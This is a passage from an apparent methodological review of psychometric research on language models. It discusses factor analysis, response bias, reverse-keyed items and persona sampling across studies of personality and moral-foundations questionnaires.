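A model's loadings are also difficult to compare with human loadings because loadings are not unique. Rotating the axes of a factor solution by any angle changes the loadings but not the correlations the solution predicts. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* explains that two groups with identical structures can therefore have very different loadings. It recommends first rotating one group's solution towards that of a reference group, a method called Procrustes or target rotation.

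Target rotation is helpful when the researcher has good grounds for the target. D'Urso and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 12 items that reflected two traits and a tendency to agree. A standard rotation towards a simple pattern mixed up the three factors, while rotation towards the known structure recovered them almost exactly. But target rotation brings the solution as close to the target as possible, so the two somewhat resemble each other even when they are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of five random factors over 30 items, Tucker's congruence coefficient between matching factors would average about zero before rotation and about 0.35 after it.

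No single cutoff for similarity rules out chance agreement on every questionnaire, because the level that chance can reach depends on the number of items and factors and on the shape of the loadings. *Revised network loadings* follows a convention in which a coefficient from 0.85 to 0.95 means fair similarity and a higher one means good similarity. *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* uses a cutoff of 0.75, citing two studies that put the upper limit of chance agreement at about 0.73 and 0.75.

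The coefficient does not subtract the average loading before comparing two columns, so two columns of positive numbers can agree closely even if they have nothing else in common. A pure yes-sayer has the same loading on every item. If the human general factor had loadings spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, the coefficient between the two would be 0.97, which counts as good similarity.

Shuffling the item labels provides a fairer comparison. The researcher

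1. rotates the model's loadings towards the human solution and records the congruence,
2. assigns the model's rows of loadings to the 30 items at random, rotates again with the same method and records the new congruence,
3. repeats the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times, and
4. checks whether the original congruence exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

Shuffling preserves the size of the loadings and how much they benefit from rotation, but removes any link between a loading and the content of its item. The yes-sayer's value of 0.97, though high, is the same after shuffling. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, apply a similar test to language models that answered a questionnaire on work engagement, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than shuffled items.

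Passing the test shows that the loadings depend on the items, but the cause may be something other than a moral disposition. The responder with shared opinions and varying firmness would pass easily. After rotation towards an ideal two-group pattern, both of its factors reach a congruence above 0.99, and shuffling destroys the match because it mixes items at 4 with items at 1.5.

Researchers can fix this by shuffling items only within each group, so that care items trade places with fairness items and binding items with other binding items. If every item in a group has the same average, the correct labels should fit this responder's answers no better than shuffled ones. There are 924 ways to divide the 12 individualizing items into six for care and six for fairness, and about 17 million ways to divide the 18 binding items equally among three foundations, which is enough for a test at the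 5% level. If averages differ within a group, researchers can first subtract the covariance predicted from firmness and yes-saying, then shuffle the items in what remains.

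## Comparing many models, each counted as one respondent

The clearest evidence on how language models differ from one another comes from questionnaires on personality and risk-taking, because many of these contain the reverse-keyed items that the MFQ lacks. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 of these questionnaires to 56 models, counted each model as one respondent, and compared the results with two large human samples. They found that the models differ mainly in response bias and very little in the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

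### Response bias in personality and risk questionnaires

The panel contained 46 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and ten proprietary ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The open-weight models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and about half had 7.5 billion or fewer. All 56 models answered the IPIP-NEO-300, a personality questionnaire of 300 statements that 20,993 people had also completed. It measures the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The other 24 instruments measured attitudes to risk, some with statements and some with choices between gambles, and 1,507 people provided answers for comparison. The models answered each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero, so their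 answers involved almost no randomness.

The average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For all five traits, the correlation was clearly negative in people and clearly positive in models:

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
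| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

The middle column leaves out five models, among them Llama 3.2 1B, that gave the same number in reply to all 300 statements.

If trait and bias are unrelated, these correlations mean that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people. These percentages are calculated from the correlations, so they are not separate evidence. The remaining 10% to 19% of the variance between models may overstate how much the models differ in personality. If all models described themselves as agreeable but some did so more firmly, the calculation would count this as a difference in the trait.

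Among the open-weight models, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between bias size and log parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open-weight models. Meyer and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because it includes only ten proprietary models.

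Some models are biased towards the upper end of the scale and others towards the lower end, so a general habit of agreeing, or of flattering the user, does not explain the pattern. The direction of the bias makes no difference to a factor analysis, since a mix of yes-sayers and no-sayers also produces a general factor.

Meyer and colleagues then asked whether the bias also explains why models' answers often look consistent. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, the average correlation between two items of a long scale is approximately

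$$\bar r \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + (1-2p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items and θ, *b* and *e* are the trait, the bias and the noise. With forward-keyed items only (*p* = 0), the bias counts as much as the trait. When half are reverse-keyed, the bias drops out and only the trait can hold the scale together.

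On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha turned negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. For people, this correlation was −0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced scales.

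Misread negations do not seem to explain these results. Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation such as "not", which language models handle unreliably, but leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items with negations changed the correlations in the table by at most 0.08. The relation between reverse-keying and consistency also held in all ten versions of the procedure, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The versions included showing the model its earlier answers, reading its probabilities instead of its text, and printing the answer scale in reverse order.

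### Applying the result to the MFQ

The MFQ's items are forward-keyed, like those of the instruments on which models looked most consistent. If its items also correlated at 0.61, a six-item foundation scale would have an alpha of 6 × 0.61 / (1 + 5 × 0.61), or about 0.90, even if the models did not differ morally at all. This alpha would therefore not show that language models have more coherent moral views than the Norwegian respondents whom Andersen and Dichas used as their benchmark, who reached only 0.62 to 0.72. A uniform bias would also make care scores correlate with authority scores at 0.90, and a single factor would account for about 61% of the variance.

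This is an inference, because Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk and say it remains open whether their findings extend to other domains. Their bias index averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality ones, perhaps because training data contain more about personality tests. A model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The strength of the bias on the MFQ therefore has to be measured directly.

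*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. In the study, 50 models were given 45 questionnaires, including the MFQ-30. Only 34 models gave a valid answer to every MFQ item. The analysis covered 32 items (the 30 scored ones and two attention checks), and parallel analysis against random data supported keeping two factors. By squared loadings, the first accounted for 23.5% of the variance and the second for about 10%.

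These figures are well below the 61% that the inference predicts. If the items had roughly equal loadings on the first factor and the second factor did not matter, the items would correlate at about 0.24, and a six-item scale would have an alpha of about 0.65, much like the Norwegian scales. Random noise probably explains part of the gap, because Plisiecki and colleagues asked each question once at a temperature of 1, while Meyer and colleagues removed the randomness. Three items from other questionnaires happened to appear twice with identical wording, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55. Noise of that size would reduce a correlation of 0.61 to about 0.34. An alpha of 0.90 is therefore better treated as a possible result of response bias on the MFQ than as an estimate of its actual effect.

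The two factors alone are also weak evidence about morality. Plisiecki and colleagues used the first to compute a summary score and did not examine whether either matched the moral foundations. The factors could reflect the individualizing and binding groups, but they could also come from the questionnaire's two parts or from differences in how firmly the models answered. With 34 models and 32 items, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise would be about 3.9, or 12% of the variance, so the loadings would be imprecise even if the factors were real.

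The same study included the Gavagai scale, whose items are statements about "gavagai", a meaningless word that respondents cannot hold real opinions about. Among the 45 models that answered all eight items, parallel analysis again kept two factors, and the first accounted for 27.9% of the variance. This figure is not directly comparable with the 23.5% for the MFQ, because shares of variance tend to be larger on short scales. The result still shows that a panel of models can produce two factors that pass a test against random data even when the items have no meaningful content.

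### One component across 45 questionnaires

For their main result, Plisiecki and colleagues examined what the questionnaires have in common. They computed one score per model for each questionnaire, using the loadings on its first factor or component, and scaled all 45 sets of scores to the same variance. They then applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the directions in which the data vary most. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. In random data with 50 models and 45 scores, the first would account for only about 8%. The first component had a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 with 32 of the 45 scores, including those for empathy, mindfulness and need for closure.

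Plisiecki and colleagues believe the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Statements about bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to correlate positively with it. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, which meant the models didn't have to claim the experiences as their own, the variance between models fell by about 61%. A score that gave more weight to the items whose variance fell most correlated at 0.86 with the component, although the score and the component both used the same original answers.

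They also had three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rate 300 items for six properties, including inner-life content and social desirability. Items about inner life correlated more positively with the component, and items that would make a respondent look good correlated more negatively. Social desirability had the larger effect, with a standardized coefficient of −0.41 compared with 0.23 for inner life. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in these correlations between items (not between models).

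Another explanation is that the models share a self-description and differ in how firmly they give it. Suppose every model tends to deny feeling dizzy or desperate and to accept flattering statements, but some answer closer to the middle of the scale. Those models would seem to report more distress and fewer virtues, just as inattentive people seemed to have symptoms of hypomania. Items about distress would then correlate positively with the component and flattering items negatively, as the ratings showed. Plisiecki and colleagues compared the questionnaires with random data, but not with simulated responders of this kind or with yes-sayers. Their model scores fit the explanation only partly. The scores ranged from 8.05 for Command R7B, a small model, to −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro, but GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so general capability is unlikely to account for all the differences.

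A preference for high numbers is less plausible. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a motivation questionnaire whose published answers run from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that numbering, models with high component scores chose low numbers on these items because they agreed with the statements. That would suggest the models responded to the wording of the answers rather than their position, which is compatible with both claiming experiences and yes-saying.

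In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found little difference between models. They assessed five Big Five inventories and gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with Plisiecki and colleagues' component, which accounts for 47.1% of the variance between questionnaire scores, because they standardized the scores first, and standardizing hides how large the original differences were.

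Four of the five personality dimensions merged in Zierahn and colleagues' data, with correlations of at least 0.92. A strong response bias could cause this. So could a shared tendency to give socially desirable answers, since most of the Big Five have a pole that people regard as better. Zierahn and colleagues found some evidence for this second explanation, as models trained to follow instructions scored higher on socially desirable traits than the versions without that training.

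### Five factors in items written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found much more structure with statements written for language models. Contreras gave 240 statements to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. The statements describe habits such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding more detail than the user asked for, and about half are reverse-keyed. He kept 100 statements that formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. When he repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, every factor reached a congruence of at least 0.957, and every scale had an alpha of at least 0.930.

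This is good evidence that the 25 models describe themselves consistently, but weaker evidence for five general dimensions, because both halves of the data come from the same models. If each model gave an arbitrary answer to each statement and repeated it on every run, the factors would replicate almost perfectly even though the items had nothing in common. With 240 unrelated items and 25 models, random matrix theory predicts that the first five factors would still explain about 30% of the variance between models. Contreras's five factors explain 31.2% of the total variance. That total also includes variation between runs of the same model, so the factors probably explain more than chance would, but only somewhat more.

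Other checks gave mixed results. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, perhaps because the data contained 375 questionnaires from only 25 models. Contreras settled on five after comparing several solutions. A confirmatory model reached a CFI of only 0.528, and a more flexible version reached 0.646. He repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. In 13 cases every factor kept a congruence of at least 0.90, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611. Contreras does not claim that the five factors would hold for a different set of models.

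Response bias does not adequately explain all five factors. The boldness and verbosity scales have few reverse-scored items, so yes-saying could inflate them. The other three scales are better balanced, and a uniform bias would have separated their forward-scored items from their reverse-scored items.

Contreras also gave his panel a standard human personality questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, in which 16 items are reverse-keyed. For extraversion, alpha was 0.932 on the forward-keyed items alone and 0.167 on the full scale, which closely resembles Meyer and colleagues' result. But the other four traits had full-scale alphas between 0.63 and 0.80, which a panel dominated by response bias would not produce. Contreras tested mostly recent, capable models and averaged 30 answers per item, while about half of Meyer and colleagues' open-weight models were small. Models like those in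 Contreras's panel may therefore differ from one another in more than their response bias.

Even the stable factors barely predicted behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five qualities. The models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at an average of 0.09 across the factors. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with 25 models this was not distinguishable from zero. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers described it as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

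### Whether the models simply share the same views

All these analyses rely on differences between models, so they cannot detect a view that every model holds. Developers train their models on much of the same text and towards similar ideals of helpfulness. If all models valued care equally, their answers to the care items would differ only through bias and noise. Bias would then account for nearly all the variance, even though a genuine concern for care influenced every answer. The 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found between models fits this objection well.

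For conscientiousness, the variance in the trait is about 6.7 times the variance in the bias among people, but only about 0.22 times among Meyer and colleagues' models. If bias varied equally in both groups, the models' trait variance would have to be about one-thirtieth of people's to produce this gap. But the open-weight models were more biased than people, so the similarity of the models' traits explains only part of the gap for them. The objection is stronger for the proprietary models, whose typical bias on conscientiousness was no larger than the median person's.

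Meyer and colleagues also found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. If the models had all described themselves as conscientious, their estimates for that trait would have been well above the midpoint. Shared moderate views don't explain the clustering either, because a moderate respondent rates both forward and reverse items near 3 on the five-point scale, and many of the models averaged clearly above or below 3 on both. A model that agrees both that it worries about things and that it keeps its cool also gets an estimate near the midpoint, because its answers contradict each other. Shared personality is therefore a poor explanation for this panel as a whole.

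The structure can also remain when all models share a view. In the study by Contreras, all 25 models rejected the idea that they were deferential, averaging between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale. They still differed consistently in how strongly they rejected it, and the deference scale had an alpha of 0.974.

The objection is more convincing for moral questionnaires, because models' average answers to them are often far from the midpoint. The models in the panel of Costa and colleagues rated care far above the midpoint and authority close to it, which yes-saying alone cannot explain. Many models therefore seem to be responding, at least partly, to the content of the care items. If a factor analysis of such a panel found no care factor, the models might still share a view about care but differ too little on it for the analysis to detect a factor.

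With enough items, differences that go beyond bias do appear. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, for example for how pleasant, concrete or masculine each word is, with five ratings per word. They split the *k*th rating of word *i* by model *j* into

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

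Here μ is the overall average, τ is the models' shared view of the word, β is the model's general bias towards high or low ratings, ι is its individual view of that word, and ε is noise. Individual views accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender. In simulated data without individual views, the analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to them.

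Models with identical opinions but varying firmness would also beat that simulation, because firmness shifts the ratings of some words more than others. A second test suggests that the models differ in more than firmness. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's individual views on one scale from either its own views on the other 13 or those of other models. The model's own views explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance. If only firmness varied, every model's deviations would follow the same pattern at a different strength, and the ratio would be about 1.

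The models therefore differ in their judgments of words in ways that neither a uniform bias nor varying firmness fully explains. How far this applies to moral views is uncertain. The only scale about morality measured whether the model relates a word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior", which has little to do with how much the model values care or authority. It was also the scale Kriegmair and Wulff singled out for substantial bias.

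### No full test on the MFQ

No published study appears to have factor-analysed MFQ answers from a panel of models and compared the result with simulated yes-sayers, position-biased responders or responders of varying firmness. Plisiecki and colleagues came closest, but they compared the MFQ only with random data.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from 17 models that answered the MFQ and questionnaires on sexism and racism. Based on studies of people, the researchers expected models with higher authority scores to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. They also expected models with higher fairness scores to score lower on hostile sexism. Both rank correlations were in the expected direction, at 0.43 and −0.37 respectively.

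The negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism is hard to explain by yes-saying, which would tend to raise both scores. It is easy to explain if all the models endorse fairness and reject hostile sexism but differ in how firmly they do so. With 17 models, however, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so chance could explain either result. Foundation scores also correlated weakly or negatively with how much the models' advice on moral dilemmas reflected the same foundation.

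Jung and colleagues chose not to calculate alpha or run a factor analysis. Both methods require a sample of individuals who differ in meaningful ways, and Jung and colleagues argue that researchers have not yet established what such a sample of language models would be. The choice of models strongly affects how weak a factor can be detected. With a panel as large as Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models, random answers to 30 items would give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.8, a threshold low enough for fairly weak factors to exceed. But if models from the same family gave nearly identical answers, the panel would in effect contain 49 respondents, and the threshold would rise to about 3.2.

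## Factor analyses of repeated and persona-prompted answers from one model

A panel of language models is always small, but a single model can fill in a questionnaire any number of times. Several groups have therefore collected hundreds of completed questionnaires from one model and factor-analysed them as if each came from a different person. The meaning of the resulting factors depends on why the model's answers differ between questionnaires.

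### Why one model's questionnaires differ

In a panel of models, the randomness of single answers weakens the correlations between items. Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately kept this randomness so that their estimate of the shared structure would err on the low side. When one model answers repeatedly under fixed settings, randomness is the only source of differences. Differences between runs can be separate from differences between models. When Contreras averaged each model's 30 runs, which removes the differences between runs, his five factors barely changed, with a congruence of at least 0.990. The factors therefore describe how models differ rather than how one model's runs differ.

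When the model answers all the items in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence later ones enough to create a factor. Suppose a model draws its first authority rating at random. On each of the other five authority items, it repeats that rating with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise draws a new one. The first rating then correlates at 0.7 with each later one, and the later ones correlate with each other at 0.49. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.56, high enough to produce a clear authority factor. This factor would only reflect the model's consistency within a conversation. The model would have no stable level of respect for authority across runs, because each run would start with a new random rating.

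In a persona sample, the choice of characters can change the correlations considerably. For example, a model might play 100 personas, half of them devout traditionalists and half secular liberals, and rate every binding item 2 points higher when it plays a traditionalist. Any two binding items then have a covariance of 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If each item also has an unrelated variance of 1, the items correlate at 0.5. With only ten traditionalists among the 100 personas, the covariance drops to 0.36 and the correlation to 0.26, although the model plays both kinds of people the same way. A binding factor in such a sample would describe how the model portrays these people, and not necessarily the judgments it makes without a persona.

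### Four hundred runs of three GPT models

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) is the most detailed study of repeated answers. It compared 365 British adults with 399 runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 of GPT-4 and 401 of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI models long since replaced by newer ones, on two personality questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 has ten items for each of six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement, cruelty and rage. The prompt listed the items one after another, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

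GPT-4 Turbo was the first model excluded from the analysis because it gave the same answer to some items in all 401 runs, and correlations can't be calculated for items whose answers never vary. It always chose "not at all like me" on the eight items about sadistic cruelty.

The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items failed a preliminary check, the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin index, which estimates how much of their variance the items share. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that these data contain no underlying factor at all, which is probably too strong. A second check, Bartlett's test, indicated that the items were correlated, and some items were at least 90% predictable from the others, although the answers lacked the broad shared variance that a factor analysis needs.

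The HEXACO-60 answers passed both checks, so Peereboom and colleagues could test the six-trait model on them. It fitted the human data only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software returned impossible correlations, greater than 1, between factors, and for GPT-4 it found no solution, so neither language model has fit indices to compare with the human ones.

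Peereboom and colleagues then extracted factors without specifying them in advance. They kept seven for the human sample, seven for GPT-4 and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo, using plots of the eigenvalues and the rule that a factor's eigenvalue should exceed 1. These counts mean little by themselves, because random answers from 400 respondents to 60 items would produce eigenvalues of up to about 1.9. The loadings are more informative. In the human sample, most items grouped with others from the same trait. In both GPT samples, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever their trait. GPT-4 also had two small factors that each grouped a few items from one trait, honesty-humility in one case and emotionality in the other.

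A uniform tendency to agree would produce a slightly different result, placing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on the same factor with opposite signs. A factor of only reverse-keyed items looks more like the one Schmitt and Stults obtained by simulating people who overlook reversals. In either case, the main dimension in the models' answers reflected the items' wording more than personality.

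Peereboom and colleagues drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. At a low temperature, a model almost always gives its most likely rating, and at a higher one it spreads its answers over more of the scale. If the most likely rating is at one end, the average moves inwards as the temperature rises. Runs at different temperatures therefore resemble respondents who hold the same opinions more or less firmly. As a check, the researchers collected another 401 runs per model at each of ten fixed temperatures and again found no sensible factors, so mixing temperatures was not what hid the human structure.

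Temperature may, however, explain a similarity between GPT-4 and people. People who score higher on honesty-humility score lower on the four dark scales, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4 showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.24. If GPT-4 describes itself as honest and not cruel, a higher temperature will lower its honesty score and raise its dark scores, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were positive, at 0.40 to 0.41 for all four scales. Their similarity suggests one common influence on the four scales rather than four separate traits.

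Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population from which every run draws a new member. They acknowledge that a model may be more like one individual, in which case a factor analysis could not recover traits. But they argue that the correlations between honesty and the dark traits should still match the human ones. That does not follow, because a correlation across people need not hold across one person's repeated answers. More honest people tend to be less cruel, but someone who answers the questionnaire 400 times need not give less cruel answers when their answers are slightly more honest. Failing to find the human factors in a model's repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a stable disposition. GPT-4 Turbo's identical answers about cruelty fit a firm disposition at least as well as they fit no disposition.

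### Personas and the best evidence for human-like traits

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), later published in a peer-reviewed version as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, provides the strongest favourable evidence. The study covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. To create variation, the researchers combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of someone who likes to remodel homes, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, giving 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items, presented separately: the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 scales of related traits such as aggression and creativity.

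The researchers considered a measurement valid only if it met four conditions. The items of each scale had to be consistent with each other. The two questionnaires had to agree on the same trait, with a correlation of at least 0.60. This correlation had to exceed the correlations with different traits, ignoring their signs, by at least 0.40 on average. The trait scores had to relate to the other 11 scales as they do in people, for example with a strong negative correlation between agreeableness and aggression. The table shows results for the second and third conditions for five of the models.

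| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Average lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction training | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The best models passed by a wide margin, and simple null responders cannot explain their results. Random answers would give correlations near zero, as Llama 2 70B did before instruction tuning. Yes-saying largely cancels out in the IPIP-NEO scores because about half of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. If all simulated respondents gave the same flattering self-description and differed only in how strongly they endorsed it, the desirable traits would rise and fall together, and different traits would correlate about as strongly as the same trait does across questionnaires. For Flan-PaLM 540B, different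 traits correlated at about 0.39 in absolute value. Differences in strength of endorsement may account for part of this correlation, but they do not explain why same-trait correlations were 0.51 higher.

Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They told the models to adopt each trait at one of nine levels, described with adjectives such as "lazy" or "hardworking", and had them write social media posts. A text-analysis program then rated the personality in the posts. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at an average of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the same adjectives shaped both the answers and the posts, so the high correlation shows that the models followed a character description in two tasks. It is only weak evidence of how they behave without one.

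None of this is a factor analysis. Serapio-García and colleagues thought the method unsuitable for their data, partly because they had reused each self-description 25 times. If the answers depended only on the self-description, the 1,250 simulated respondents would be equivalent to only 50. With 300 random items, the largest eigenvalue would be about 11.9 for 50 independent respondents, compared with 2.2 for 1,250.

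They nevertheless ran an exploratory analysis on the 13 models whose data passed the preliminary checks, extracting five factors from each. They named each factor after the trait whose items loaded on it most strongly. More than 72% of the items loaded on their own trait's factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with under 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. If items were assigned to factors at random, about 20% would match, or somewhat more because the researchers named the factors after seeing the loadings.

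The two best models did well above chance, but neither showed a clean factor structure. Flan-PaLM's neuroticism factor correlated at only 0.38 with its ordinary neuroticism score, and GPT-4o's extraversion factor correlated at only 0.41 with its extraversion score. In each model, at least one trait looked sound when the researchers averaged its 60 items but did not form a clear factor.

### Agreement with opposite statements

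Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without any persona, and compared the answers with those of more than a million people. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers measured this agree bias as the average of the forward-keyed items minus the average of the recoded reverse-keyed items, which is twice the bias estimate $\hat b$ introduced earlier. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, so their ratings were about 0.3 and 0.75 points too high on a five-point scale. Even GPT-4 had a larger bias than 89% of the people.

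In a second experiment, the models answered the 60-item BFI-2, another Big Five questionnaire, as 100 personas from Serapio-García and colleagues' study. Human answers to the BFI-2 form five blocks, in which the 12 items of a trait load on one component and the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have opposite signs. None of the models' answers formed these blocks, whether the researchers asked the items separately or in one conversation. GPT-4's answers partly separated the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones, but the other two models' answers did not.

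In Sühr and colleagues' confirmatory tests, GPT-4's answers to the items for a single trait were about as consistent with one another as people's were, but the model did not distinguish the five traits well enough. When the researchers fitted one factor to each trait on its own, the average CFI was 0.74 when the questions were asked separately and 0.78 when they were asked in one conversation, close to the 0.79 found in people. When they fitted all five traits together, the CFI was 0.53 and 0.58, compared with 0.71 in people who had answered the other Big Five questionnaire.

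These low values should be interpreted with some caution because the sample is small. A model with five correlated factors and 60 items has 130 parameters to estimate (60 loadings, 60 residual variances and ten factor correlations) from only 100 questionnaires. Fit indices are unreliable with so few questionnaires for so many parameters, and it is not fair to compare them with indices from a much larger human sample.

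When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire without personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. To create variation, they fixed the answer to the first item at one of the five options and let the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. Llama 2's answers then fell into two components. The researchers had varied only that first answer, so the components here evidently arose from the model's reaction to its own earlier answers.

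### How both studies could be right

The two studies tested some of the same models, or close versions of them, and their results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the table above, same-trait correlations must exceed different-trait correlations by 0.40. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls well short of this, and Llama 2-Chat 70B just misses it. These are also two of the three models in which Sühr and colleagues found no separation of the five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues' clearest successes were Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, which Sühr and colleagues did not test.

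Questionnaire length also matters. Suppose that items on the same trait correlate at only 0.15 and items on different traits at 0.05. A score averaged over 60 items per trait, as in the IPIP-NEO, would then have a reliability of 0.91, and two different traits would correlate at 0.30. These values would meet Serapio-García and colleagues' criteria. With the BFI-2's 12 items per trait, the same item correlations would give a reliability of 0.68. The loadings of single items would be below 0.4, which would be hard to tell from noise in a sample of 100. Sühr and colleagues say the results may differ because the IPIP-NEO is longer or because PaLM was better at simulating people.

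The agree bias also does not contradict the favourable results. Sühr and colleagues measured it without personas, as an average level. It could create or hide factors only if its strength varied between personas.

### What later studies of simulated respondents found

More recent results lie between these two. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) concludes that human factor models fit language models' answers poorly and that the factors found in the answers hardly resemble human ones. However, it bases this on work by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues, and other studies have found a partial match.

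*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) applied the kind of factor analysis behind the HEXACO personality model to answers from generative agents, which are characters played by a language model. With six factors, the agents' answers reproduced extraversion and agreeableness, but not emotionality or conscientiousness. With seven factors, emotionality and a lack of conscientiousness also appeared, along with a dimension running from bold and adventurous to soft-spoken and leisurely that has no counterpart in the HEXACO model.

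A questionnaire on how students organize their own learning gave similar results. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) analysed answers generated separately by five models. Theory predicts five factors, and parallel analysis supported four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMA. Claude's five factors still differed from the predicted ones, because one of them combined three intended factors (use of learning strategies, interest in the material and self-regulation). The reverse-keyed items correctly loaded in the opposite direction to the others, which uniform yes-saying cannot explain. This is a clear improvement on the result of Peereboom and colleagues, who found that reverse-keyed items formed their own factor.

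*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) instead gives each simulated respondent a position on the Big Five traits from the outset. On 20 personality items held back from training, the similarity between the simulated and human factors was between 0.85 and 0.87, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the human sample. The correlations between the traits closely followed the human pattern, but the researchers had built that pattern into the simulated positions. Even with the traits supplied, the neuroticism factor was noticeably weaker than in people. The experiment shows that a language model can turn a given set of traits into fairly realistic answers, but not that it would arrive at those traits by itself.

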